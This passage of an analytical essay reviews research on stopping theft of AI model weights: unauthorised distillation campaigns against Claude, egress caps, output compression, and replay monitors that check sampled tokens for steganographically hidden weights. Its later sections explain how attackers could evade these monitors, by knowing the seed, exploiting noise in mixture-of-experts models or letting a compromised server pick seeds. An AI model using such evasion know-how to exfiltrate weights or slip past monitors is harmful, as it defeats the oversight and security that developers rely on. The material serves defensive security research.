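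| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.003 seconds | The encrypted file |

A cap ten times stricter would delay the theft of the adapter by less than a day. It would also slow the organisation's own work, since Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a team of AI safety researchers sends out about 0.7 GB a day.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also train a copy of the model through distillation, which involves sending the model a large number of questions, saving the answers and training another model to respond in the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The controls described so far offer little protection when a competitor does it without permission, because the answers are meant to go to outside users.

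The best-documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it accused seven Chinese companies and attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba. That campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

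According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, then used the records to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly instead passed their own customers' questions to Claude in secret and trained on the replies.

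The amount of data is small. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens at two bytes each, 151 million answers come to about 300 GB. Even three million answers a day would take up only 6 GB, or 0.6% of the traffic of a service that sends out 1 TB a day. An egress limit loose enough for ordinary customers would have let the whole campaign through.

Such campaigns are also hard to spot from individual requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Companies that resell access replace any accounts that are closed, so closing them is not enough. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

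Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. It says it identified the companies in the February cases from network addresses and details attached to the requests, with some confirmation from industry partners. OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a US House committee, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. In a joint warning in September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar.

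It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Anthropic says distillation gives a competitor powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. But the number of exchanges measures the effort put into copying, not how much Qwen gained from it, and Qwen would have improved somewhat without Claude.

Ordinary defences can make copying harder. Infobae reports that Zhipu, another of the accused companies, first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced Fable model, but found its defences harder to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This supports spending on account checks and monitoring, which protect the public service in a way that stronger security around the weights cannot.

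### Replies from supporters of stronger controls

Buildings and chips have long lead times, which is a good reason to start on them before ordinary security is finished. If SL3 takes one year and an isolated site takes three, a company that does one after the other needs four years. A company that starts both now needs three, and it can begin with plans and prototypes while most of the money goes to SL3. Putting SL3 first in this year's budget makes sense, but it doesn't justify postponing every decision about SL5.

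Supporters can also argue that a stolen copy of the weights does more lasting harm than temporary use, because an owner can cancel an API key or retake the servers but cannot recall a copy. A model trained on the original's answers can't be recalled either, and Anthropic warns that it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But it is usually less capable than the original, and the rival has to collect new answers to keep up. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

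Outsiders can distil a model, which means training a copy on its answers, only if they can query it, and the network in the SL5 draft has no public service. Distillation is therefore a strong objection to spending heavily on protecting the weights of a public chatbot, but a weak objection to protecting a secret model that automates AI research. An insider could still collect some of the secret model's answers, but probably not millions of them without being noticed.

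The argument about permanent harm is less convincing for training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model, and nobody can make a thief forget them. Their value does fall, though, as other researchers make the same discoveries or find better methods.

But the ease of protecting a secret matters as well as its value. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation. Spending money on guarding weights may therefore prevent more harm than spending the same amount on guarding methods, even if the methods are worth more.

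Much of the work to protect weights also helps protect training methods. RAND's SL3 framework and the SL5 draft adapt the same government catalogue, and Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on 43 controls that need years of planning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection for the weights as a starting point for protecting methods, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of those methods. Checks on insiders help with both, since the same employee might describe a training method to a rival or smuggle out a drive containing the weights.

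The two programmes probably compete most for skilled people. Builders can put up a shielded room while the security team works through RAND's 262 controls. But the engineers who would close forgotten accounts and review access rights may be the same ones the company needs to design a key service or check an accelerator's firmware.

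## Can the limit be set low enough while customers are served?

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. In the running example, a service with 1 TB of weights sends out 1 TB of text a day, so a thief who could use the whole cap could steal the weights in a day. The owner can set a lower cap only if real traffic is lighter than this or the same answers can be sent in fewer bytes.

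### How much text a leading model sends out

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research hoped traffic would be light, partly because of Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. He did not expect customers to put vastly more text through a model than it was trained on, and he expected most of their text to be input. He therefore thought a model might generate roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters.

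As an example of enormous use, Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 writing a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in all. That amount no longer looks large. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier. If a tenth of those tokens were output, Google's models would write 800 trillion in two and a half months. The comparison is a little unfair to Greenblatt, since Google counts all its models and he meant only a company's best one.

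The 1 TB a day in the running example matches Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's output. They started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They guessed that OpenAI handles four times as many, and that half are output. But in a footnote they convert a trillion tokens at two bytes each into 500 GB, which should be 2 TB. Correcting this raises the estimate to 4 TB a day. Half is probably too high a share for output, as they acknowledge. A commenter on the post used OpenRouter's numbers to put the share at about a tenth, which would lower the corrected estimate to 0.8 TB.

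The same commenter estimated that each large data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that leading models have 1 to 10 TB of weights. The upper end of the traffic range relies on Google's traffic growing 16-fold in the eight months after July 2025. By May 2026 it had grown only about threefold, which gives about 2 TB a day for each site under the commenter's other guesses (a tenth of tokens are output, and Google has ten data centres).

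Traffic is still growing quickly, though. Google said in May that its models were processing roughly 19 billion tokens a minute for outside developers. By late October the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. At that growth rate, a company using half the capacity of a fixed-rate link would outgrow it in about seven months.

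A model with 1 TB of weights that sends out 1 TB a day will send out 365 times the size of its weights in a year. This is within the few orders of magnitude that Greenblatt allowed for, but he hoped compression could bring the lifetime total below the size of the weights. To achieve that at this rate, the company would have to compress the model's answers to less than 0.3% of their original size.

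### Sending only what a weaker model would not have guessed

Greenblatt's main proposal for shrinking answers is arithmetic coding, a way of storing text that uses a language model's predictions. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and storing a token with probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, so predictable tokens take almost no space. The size of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens.

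The company keeps the strong model inside the protected site and puts a copy of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on each side of the boundary. Suppose a customer asks when water boils, and the strong model's answer begins "Water boils at". The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability under the weak model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| boils | 1/2 | 1 bit |
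| at | 7/8 | 0.2 bits |

The three tokens compress to 3.2 bits in total. Without compression, each would take 17 bits, enough to identify one entry in a vocabulary of about 100,000, and all three would take about 50.

To use fractions of a bit, the encoder works on a line from 0 to 1. It gives "Water" a quarter of the line, "boils" half of that quarter, and "at" seven-eighths of that piece. This leaves a stretch about 0.11 wide, and four binary digits are enough to identify a point in it. The machine outside already has the question, so it can run the same weak model, divide the line the same way and recover the tokens. The encoder rounds up to a whole number of bits only once per message, so rounding adds little to the length of a long answer. However, a token to which the weak model assigned a one in 1,000 chance takes about 10 bits.

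Greenblatt also proposed training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and training the strong one to write text that the weak one can easily predict. He hoped to reach 0.1 bits per token. In a small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger, the figure fell below one bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. Roger's models always chose their most likely token, which makes text easier to predict.

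### What the compression experiments found

In a larger test, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their original size. In a separate comparison, ordinary compression programs such as gzip only reduced text to between 0.36 and 0.49 of its original size.

They then sorted the conversations by topic and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. The right adapter brought the size down to 0.09, and even a wrong one averaged 0.13. A program that saw only the customer's question picked the right adapter 55% of the time, which still brought the size down to 0.10. Role-play conversations compressed best, to 0.05.

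Arithmetic coding returns exactly the text that the strong model wrote. Companies can compress output further if they accept a different text with the same content. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the result. A single rewrite came to 0.039 of the original size, and the smallest of ten to 0.034. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the researchers did not test whether the shorter solutions were as clear or as useful for teaching, and a customer who orders a contract or a computer program needs the whole text.

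The table converts these results into theft times for the running example, assuming that the cap equals the average compressed traffic and that the thief can use all of it. The last column gives the times for a thief who first compresses the weights 16-fold.

| Method | Size of answers | Daily cap | Time to steal 1 TB | With compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
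| Arithmetic coding | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| The same, with adapters | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
| Short rewrite, then coding | 0.034 | 34 GB | 29 days | 1.8 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 0.0037 to 0.0006 | 3.7 to 0.6 GB | 9 months to 4.6 years | 17 to 104 days |

Even plain arithmetic coding is not ready to deploy. Both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because small rounding differences between machines can garble everything after the first mismatch. A company can use identical hardware and software on both sides, or restart the coding at intervals to limit the damage, but Rinberg and colleagues still call reliable compression across different machines an open problem.

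### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main tests, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The large model inside, Opus 4.5, answers them, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't need to cross the boundary, because a copy of the small model on the inside can generate the same ones from the same prompt. Only ten bits leave, compared with 18,000 for a typical answer to a competition mathematics problem.

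Rinberg and colleagues tested this on problems that Haiku got wrong and a larger model got right. It corrected Haiku on 23% to 72% of these problems in easier tests and 7% to 38% in harder ones.

Those figures overstate how much knowledge the ten bits carry. The 72% comes from just 12 number theory problems. Haiku recovered almost as much when it answered its own questions, with 19% instead of 23% on school mathematics and 36% instead of 38% on programming. It did better alone on one competition mathematics test. The clearest benefit from Opus was in geometry, where recovery rose from 28% to 37%. Opus could also consult the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do in normal service.

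In their post, Rinberg and colleagues call the method "not ready to be put into production" because it works for only some answers. They consider unnoticed failures unacceptable in most sensitive settings. They tested it only on questions with checkable answers, so its value for advice or creative writing is unknown.

A company could fall back on arithmetic coding whenever the large model detected a failure, but the failures would then make up nearly all the traffic. If the questions worked for half the text and the rest shrank to 0.09 of its size, the average would be about 0.045 and the theft would take 22 days. The questions would have to work for about 97% of the text to reach the 250 days that Rinberg and colleagues calculate for a perfected version.

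### Images, speech and agents

All these savings apply to text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how much data a service sends an average user each day:

| What the user receives | Data per day |
|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 bits |
| The text and one image | 12 million bits |
| The same, with half an hour of speech | 243 million bits |
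| The same, with half an hour of video | 9.2 billion bits |

A single image therefore multiplies the traffic by about 50, which more than cancels the saving from arithmetic coding with adapters. These figures already include standard compression of the images, sound and video.

Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the systems that send images and speech to users. The language model could then send out a description or script under the cap, and another system outside could generate the image or read the words aloud. This is harder when one model produces both text and images, because its weights have to be on the servers that generate the images.

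Agents, which carry out long tasks through many small steps, also generate far more traffic than a chat. Rinberg and colleagues estimated 0.7 GB a day for a team of about 20 AI safety researchers who use agents such as Claude Code. That is about 35 MB per person, over 1,000 times the text-only figure above, though the comparison is rough because network traffic includes packaging around the text. An agent sends less across the boundary if it works inside the site, because it can send just the result, whereas an agent on the customer's computer must send every command.

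### Busy days and quick replies

A daily budget allows for busy hours, but the company has to set it for the busiest day, so compression helps less than you would expect from the averages. If a product launch can triple the 90 GB daily average that is possible with adapters, the cap must be 270 GB. On ordinary days, a thief can then use the spare 180 GB to take the weights in under six days without delaying any answers to customers.

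Rinberg and colleagues expect that leaving room for peaks in demand would keep the limit within the same order of magnitude. They suggest a "token bucket", a counter that builds up an allowance at a steady rate and lets the service use it in bursts. But a busy week would need a large allowance, which a thief could also use.

Customers also expect to see an answer appear while the model is still writing it. Sending it in small pieces wastes space, because each message needs a header with an address and other labels. With adapters, ten tokens take about 14 bits (1.4 bits each), while standard internet headers take at least 320 bits. Greenblatt would bundle ten tokens from each of, say, 128 conversations into one message and write a new network protocol with shorter headers. The delay would be small, but engineers would have to build and secure the protocol.

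### Thieves can compress too

A thief can compress weights further than their owner normally would. The owner needs a model that runs efficiently as soon as it loads, while a thief can spend time and computing power repairing the model after the theft. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it briefly. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

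It is less clear how well this works on a frontier model. A 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% when the model was compressed to 2.26 bits per parameter, though it received only a twentieth of the retraining. A 70-billion-parameter model seemed to compress much better, but Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the numbers matched, not how well the model performed. Compression also shrinks the file less if the owner already stores each parameter in one byte, because going to one bit then makes the file eight times smaller, not 16.

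Even an eightfold reduction in the size of the thief's file would cancel most of the owner's elevenfold gain from arithmetic coding with adapters, and a 16-fold reduction would more than cancel it. The owner can do little to prevent this. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the thief's file grew by only 3% to 10%.

An owner can instead decide how long a theft must take and work out how many customers that allows. If a thief can compress the 1 TB of weights to 62.5 GB, the owner must cap outgoing data at 625 MB a day for the theft to take 100 days. If answers are compressed to 9% of their original size, that cap allows about 3.5 billion tokens a day, enough to send half a million people ten pages each. A company could serve selected businesses or its own staff this way, but it could not run a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. For a service of that size,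 a cap mainly prevents very fast theft, so the owner also needs checks on the answers. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the two.

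## How much can be hidden in a model's answers?

Compressing answers lets the owner lower the cap on outgoing data. Replaying a sample of answers on a trusted machine reduces the share of that cap a thief can use. Replaying matters most against slow theft, which hides the stolen data in normal-looking answers.

### Word choice as a code

Steganography means hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary. An attacker can hide a lot in a language model's answers because more than one next word usually fits. If "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, an attacker who controls the server can send "big" for a zero and "large" for a one. An accomplice with a customer account then reads the bit from the answer.

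If an attacker could choose any token, each one would carry about 17 bits, but the answer would be gibberish and a simple filter would catch it. A careful attacker chooses only among tokens that are likely under the model. One way to do this is to run arithmetic coding, which an owner can use to compress answers, in reverse. The attacker encrypts the stolen data so that it looks random, then "decompresses" it into text as if it were a compressed answer. Each token then appears about as often as it would if the model had sampled it normally. A perplexity filter would not flag the text, because it is as predictable as an ordinary answer.

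A better filter would not rule out hidden messages. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if basic cryptography works, then for any practical filter there is a way to hide messages that triggers it barely more often than honest text does. Rinberg and colleagues cite this theorem in their 2025 paper on checking answers. The method in the theorem may be too slow to use, so this is a limit in principle. But the length of the hidden message also depends on how unpredictable honest answers are, so an owner can reduce how much can be hidden by making answers more predictable.

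### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Answers vary because the server picks each token partly at random. A program generates the sequence of random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the owner fixes and records the seed, a second machine can compute which token an uncompromised server would have picked.

Many servers use a method called Gumbel-Max sampling. The model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The server adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), and picks the token with the largest sum:

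ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln u) and u is a random number between 0 and 1

This formula selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens and T = 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Random number from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 2.0 | 49% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| large | 1.8 | 40% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| huge | 0.5 | 11% | −0.3 | 0.2 |

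"Large" wins the draw by 0.6, although "big" was more likely beforehand. If a compromised server sends "big" instead to encode a zero, a checking machine with the same model and seed will find that "large" should have won.

The checking machine reads the prompt and the served answer together in one pass, which gives the logits at every position, and then compares the tokens one by one. It doesn't generate its own answer because a single different word could change the rest of the text.

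### Why honest servers disagree

A single mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong, because computers round their results and the order of an addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

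Accelerators add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling, and the order can slightly change how the result is rounded. These rounding differences can have larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, because even a tiny one can change which sub-networks it uses.

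Rounding errors of a few hundredths could not reverse a lead of 0.6. But if the seed had given "large" 0.31 instead of 0.9, the sums for "big" and "large" would have been 2.10 and 2.11, close enough that two machines could easily pick different words even if neither had been tampered with.

Such disagreements are uncommon. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three candidates. Their method, Token-DiFR, scores a served token by how far it trails the token the checker would have picked. A match scores zero, and "big" in the example would score 0.6. The method needs only the answer and the seed from the server.

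Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to catch faults. They mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to some English prompts. Their check, Token-DiFR, could distinguish a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build a check that would also expose a thief.

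The check worked less well when the honest servers used different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from NVIDIA A100 and H200 accelerators running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Honest answers then varied so much that the standard score could not reliably detect a server using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the checker and server used matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

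Comparing compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations revealed the 4-bit rounding after only two tokens. Fingerprints are less useful against steganography because they show only that the right model processed the text, and an attacker can choose the words first and then run that model on them.

### A game between a thief and a warden

Rinberg and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold against any way of hiding data, including unknown ones. They described the theft as a game. An attacker inside the server receives a string of random bits, which stand for the weights, and must hide them in an answer. A warden compares that answer with the one the prompt and seed should produce. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside reads the answer, and the pair win only if the accomplice recovers every bit. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and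 leaves the pair with barely a better chance of winning than if they guessed the bits.

There are three proven limits on how much hidden information an unflagged answer can carry. The simplest comes from counting. If the warden would accept 1,024 versions of an answer, the choice among them carries at most 10 bits. The two stricter limits assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. The figures below for those two also make the simplifying assumption that the warden accepts two tokens at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else.

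| Limit | Does the accomplice know the seed? | Conditions on the server | Hidden bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | None beyond the basic trust assumptions | At most log₂ of the number of accepted tokens |
| Limited search | No | Long seed, and too little time to try many alternative answers | Slightly over 0.02 |
| No looking ahead | No | Long seed, and each random number arrives only after the server has committed to the previous token | About 0.0003 |

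The last figure is a correction. Rinberg and colleagues describe this limit as the strongest, but their printed formula gives 0.86 bits at these settings, far looser than the limit above it. The formula seems to count every forced token as wrong, but about half will match the intended bit by chance. Accounting for that gives 0.0003 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues expect a skilled attacker could get close to the counting limit. They think the other two limits overstate what an attacker could send, because nobody has found a good code for an accomplice who doesn't have the seed.

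### The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B

To apply the counting limit, the warden needs a rule for which tokens to accept. Rinberg and colleagues use a likelihood score, which estimates the chance that an honest server with normal rounding noise would have picked a given token under the recorded seed. A token that scores above a threshold is "safe". A token that scores below it is "suspicious" if its logit is among the model's highest (the top eight in their main result) and "dangerous" if it isn't. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits, because it is one of eight.

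Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. In the running example, the most data that could leave in a day falls from 1 TB to 5 GB, so a one-day theft takes 200 days. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. They calculated these limits from honest answers and did not stage an attack.

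The reported false-positive rate is below 0.01%, meaning that the warden flags fewer than one in 10,000 honest tokens as dangerous. This is easy to misread as a rate of 0.01, or one token in 100. At that rate, 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, and the rule would be useless.

Even if only one token in 10,000 is wrongly flagged, about 5% of honest answers of that length will contain a flag. A company that sends out 5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day and checks one answer in 10,000 would flag about 5,000 tokens as dangerous each day without any attack. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many flags justify an alarm.

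### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can keep the evidence in each answer too weak to act on. The owner could combine evidence across answers, but a monitor that checks it after every answer has more chances to raise a false alarm the longer it runs.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) offer a solution based on betting in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They first collect honest answers and record how often one contains a mismatch, and how far the correct token was ahead of the next-best token at that position. This gives seven kinds of event, from any mismatch to a mismatch where the correct token had a very wide lead. For each kind, they calculate a cautious upper limit on how often it happens in honest answers.

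The monitor keeps a tally for each kind of event, starting at 1. Suppose an honest answer triggers the event at most 10% of the time. At the largest bet allowed, an answer that triggers the event multiplies the tally by 5.5, and an answer that doesn't halves it. Even at 10%, 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so an honest server's tally does not grow on average. If a dishonest server triggers the event every time, five answers push the tally above 5,000.

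The alarm goes off when the average of the seven tallies reaches 200. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 200 chance of ever multiplying their money by 200, however long they play. That adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a false alarm. Another 0.5 points cover the chance that the honest answers collected at the start were unusually clean. The chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is therefore at most 1%, provided later honest traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate it.

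Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers. The first doesn't know the seed and chooses between tokens with similar logits, such as "big" and "large". It cannot tell that the random numbers have put "large" 0.6 ahead of "big", so it often causes mismatches that rounding could not explain. The second knows the seed and hides bits only in near-ties, sending the correct token for a zero and the runner-up for a one. The table gives the highest rate they tested for the second attacker.

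| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: bits per token | Median answers before alarm | With the seed: bits per token | Caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.1045 | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.1831 | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.1587 | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.1203 | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

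The monitor caught every attack made without the seed and raised no alarm on honest traffic. Attackers with the seed often escaped detection on the last two models, which are both mixtures of experts. Honest servers running these models disagreed more often, even when the correct token had a wide lead, which made attacks harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design causes this.

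They also ran the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised false alarms on 98% to 100% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every attack without the seed. The false alarms are unsurprising because the 250 honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B contained about 52,000 tokens, so one false flag per 10,000 tokens would produce about five.

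The settings partly explain the missed attacks. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allowed for so much rounding noise that a token could trail by about 3.5 and still count as safe, so "big" would have passed easily. Rinberg and colleagues had also tried much smaller allowances and had never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. The comparison is good evidence that single flags make a poor alarm, but weaker evidence against the likelihood score itself.

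The test was small. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues resampled the same 250 answers to make 1,000 streams for each setting, so the streams were not independent trials. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote all three papers on replay, and no outside group appears to have tested the method.

### How fast the weights could leak unnoticed

The attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B that the monitor never caught carried 0.0304 bits per token. At 5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day, the number in 1 TB of text at two bytes each, it would leak:

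0.0304 × 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9 billion bytes, or 1.9 GB a day

Stealing 1 TB would take about 526 days. The last column of the next table assumes the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika thought possible.

| Channel | Bits per token | Data per day | Time for 1 TB | With compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token, no checks | 16 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Counting limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.08 | 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
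| Attack on OLMoE-1B-7B, rarely caught | 0.0464 | 2.9 GB | 345 days | 22 days |
| Attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B, never caught | 0.0304 | 1.9 GB | 526 days | 33 days |

The 526-day figure is a very long extrapolation from a test stream of 250 answers, which carried only about 265 bytes of hidden data. At that rate, a terabyte would take nearly a trillion answers. The attack could continue indefinitely if it triggers events no more often than the monitor's limits for honest traffic, because the tallies would never grow. If it exceeds those limits even slightly, the monitor will eventually detect it.

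The owner can tighten those limits by collecting more honest answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used only 125 to set them. With so few, the monitor has to allow for an event it has never recorded occurring in up to 5.6% of honest answers. With 100,000 answers, that limit would fall to 0.007%. The monitor might then catch some of the attackers that escaped in the test, although a larger sample would not remove the real noise that conceals them.

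The calculation also assumes that the thief's accomplice can read every answer the service sends. If the accomplice's accounts received 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 144 years. Both attacks also need the service to reveal the model's probabilities for the leading tokens so that the accomplice can decode the answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface has no field for these probabilities, OpenAI does not advertise them for GPT-5.6, and Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3. An attacker could still design a slower code that uses only the words.

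Replay would let an owner serve more people at the same level of risk. Suppose a company wanted any theft of compressed weights to take at least 100 days. With only a cap on compressed answers, it could send half a million people ten pages each a day. If replay also limited hidden data to 0.08 bits per token, and only checked answers could leave, it could serve about nine million. The gain is 18-fold rather than 200-fold because the reductions from the two methods don't multiply. The hidden bits are in the words the customer reads, and compressing an answer for transport doesn't change how many words there are.

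### Running the checking machine

Replay takes little compute if the owner checks only a sample. When an attacker has altered 1% of answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Reading a finished answer also uses chips three to five times more efficiently than writing one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one accelerator doing these checks could be enough for about 200,000 that serve customers.

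Suppose the owner checks one answer in 10,000 with the betting monitor. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker without the seed would typically trigger the alarm after 14 checked answers, or about 140,000 served ones. By then the attacker would have leaked about 0.6 MB, which is less than a millionth of the weights but far more than an encryption key. An attacker who altered only 1% of answers could probably stay below limits based on 125 calibration answers, but would need 36 years to send a terabyte.

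Sampling detects a theft only after some data has been stolen. To block suspicious answers before they leave, the owner would have to replay every answer, which would take roughly a fifth to a third of the computing used to write it. Customers would also have to wait for a complete answer instead of watching it appear.

The checking machine needs a copy of the weights, so it is one more place to steal them from. Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting it send out only its pass-or-fail decisions. In the example above, it would check about 180,000 answers a day. At one bit per decision, a thief who completely controlled the machine would need more than 100,000 years to send out a terabyte.

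A more realistic danger is that an attacker takes over the checker and makes it approve everything. Rinberg and colleagues propose isolating the checker's machine, simplifying its code, and either running the checker inside a TEE or using a version of its code from before the break-in. But the TEE still depends on firmware, and the old code may contain the flaw that let the attacker in.

False logs are also still a problem. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a short fingerprint of each record in a ledger, but this reveals only changes an attacker makes after the server writes the record. A separate device on the outgoing line could record the real answers, but only if it can read them. In confidential inference, the answer is already encrypted for the customer when it leaves the TEE. An owner who wanted both protections would have to let the checker read customers' conversations, probably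 inside a TEE of its own.

### Keeping the seed from the server

The strongest results assume that the attacker doesn't know the seed. But the server uses random numbers generated from the seed to pick its tokens, and in an ordinary system anyone who controls the server can read them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that hiding the seed would take an isolated sampler or a protocol in which the server commits to its output before the seed is revealed. They don't assume that the seed would stay secret if the server were fully compromised. If all the software is compromised, an owner without isolated sampling hardware should plan for an attacker who knows the seed.

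Letting the server choose the seed would be worse. A compromised server could try about 1,000 seeds, generate the start of the answer with each, and keep a seed that makes the opening words encode ten stolen bits. The model would really produce that answer with that seed, so a replay would find no mismatch. With about 1.8 billion answers a day, this would leak 2.2 GB daily. A trusted machine therefore has to assign the seed to each request, and the server must not be able to request another.

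Attackers can also choose their prompts. For example, they could ask the model for random numbers, which might seem a good place to hide data. One of the researchers behind the replay method tried something similar. He or she gave 99 random numbers to Llama 3.3 70B and asked for one more, with the temperature at zero. Ten attempts produced only two different numbers. But other prompts may create more near-ties than the ordinary conversations in the tests, a question Rinberg and colleagues leave open.

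Replay can miss a hidden message if the attacker has altered the approved model itself, because a checker running the same altered weights would reproduce the message and report a match. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, trained five open models to take secrets from their prompts and hide them in fluent text.

### From small models to production

The owner has to calibrate the betting monitor on normal disagreement while the servers are known to be clean. If an attacker is already stealing weights during calibration, the theft becomes part of the baseline. An owner who assumes all ordinary software is compromised would have to calibrate on separate, trusted machines with the same chips and software. A new model, a software update or a change in what customers ask can invalidate the calibration.

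Production systems also differ from the ones in the tests. Many use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Some versions accept any draft token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, which gives an attacker more choices that look honest. Production answers can be much longer than the 512 tokens that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allowed. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, an honest mismatch is almost certain, so the monitor would probably have to divide long answers into pieces.

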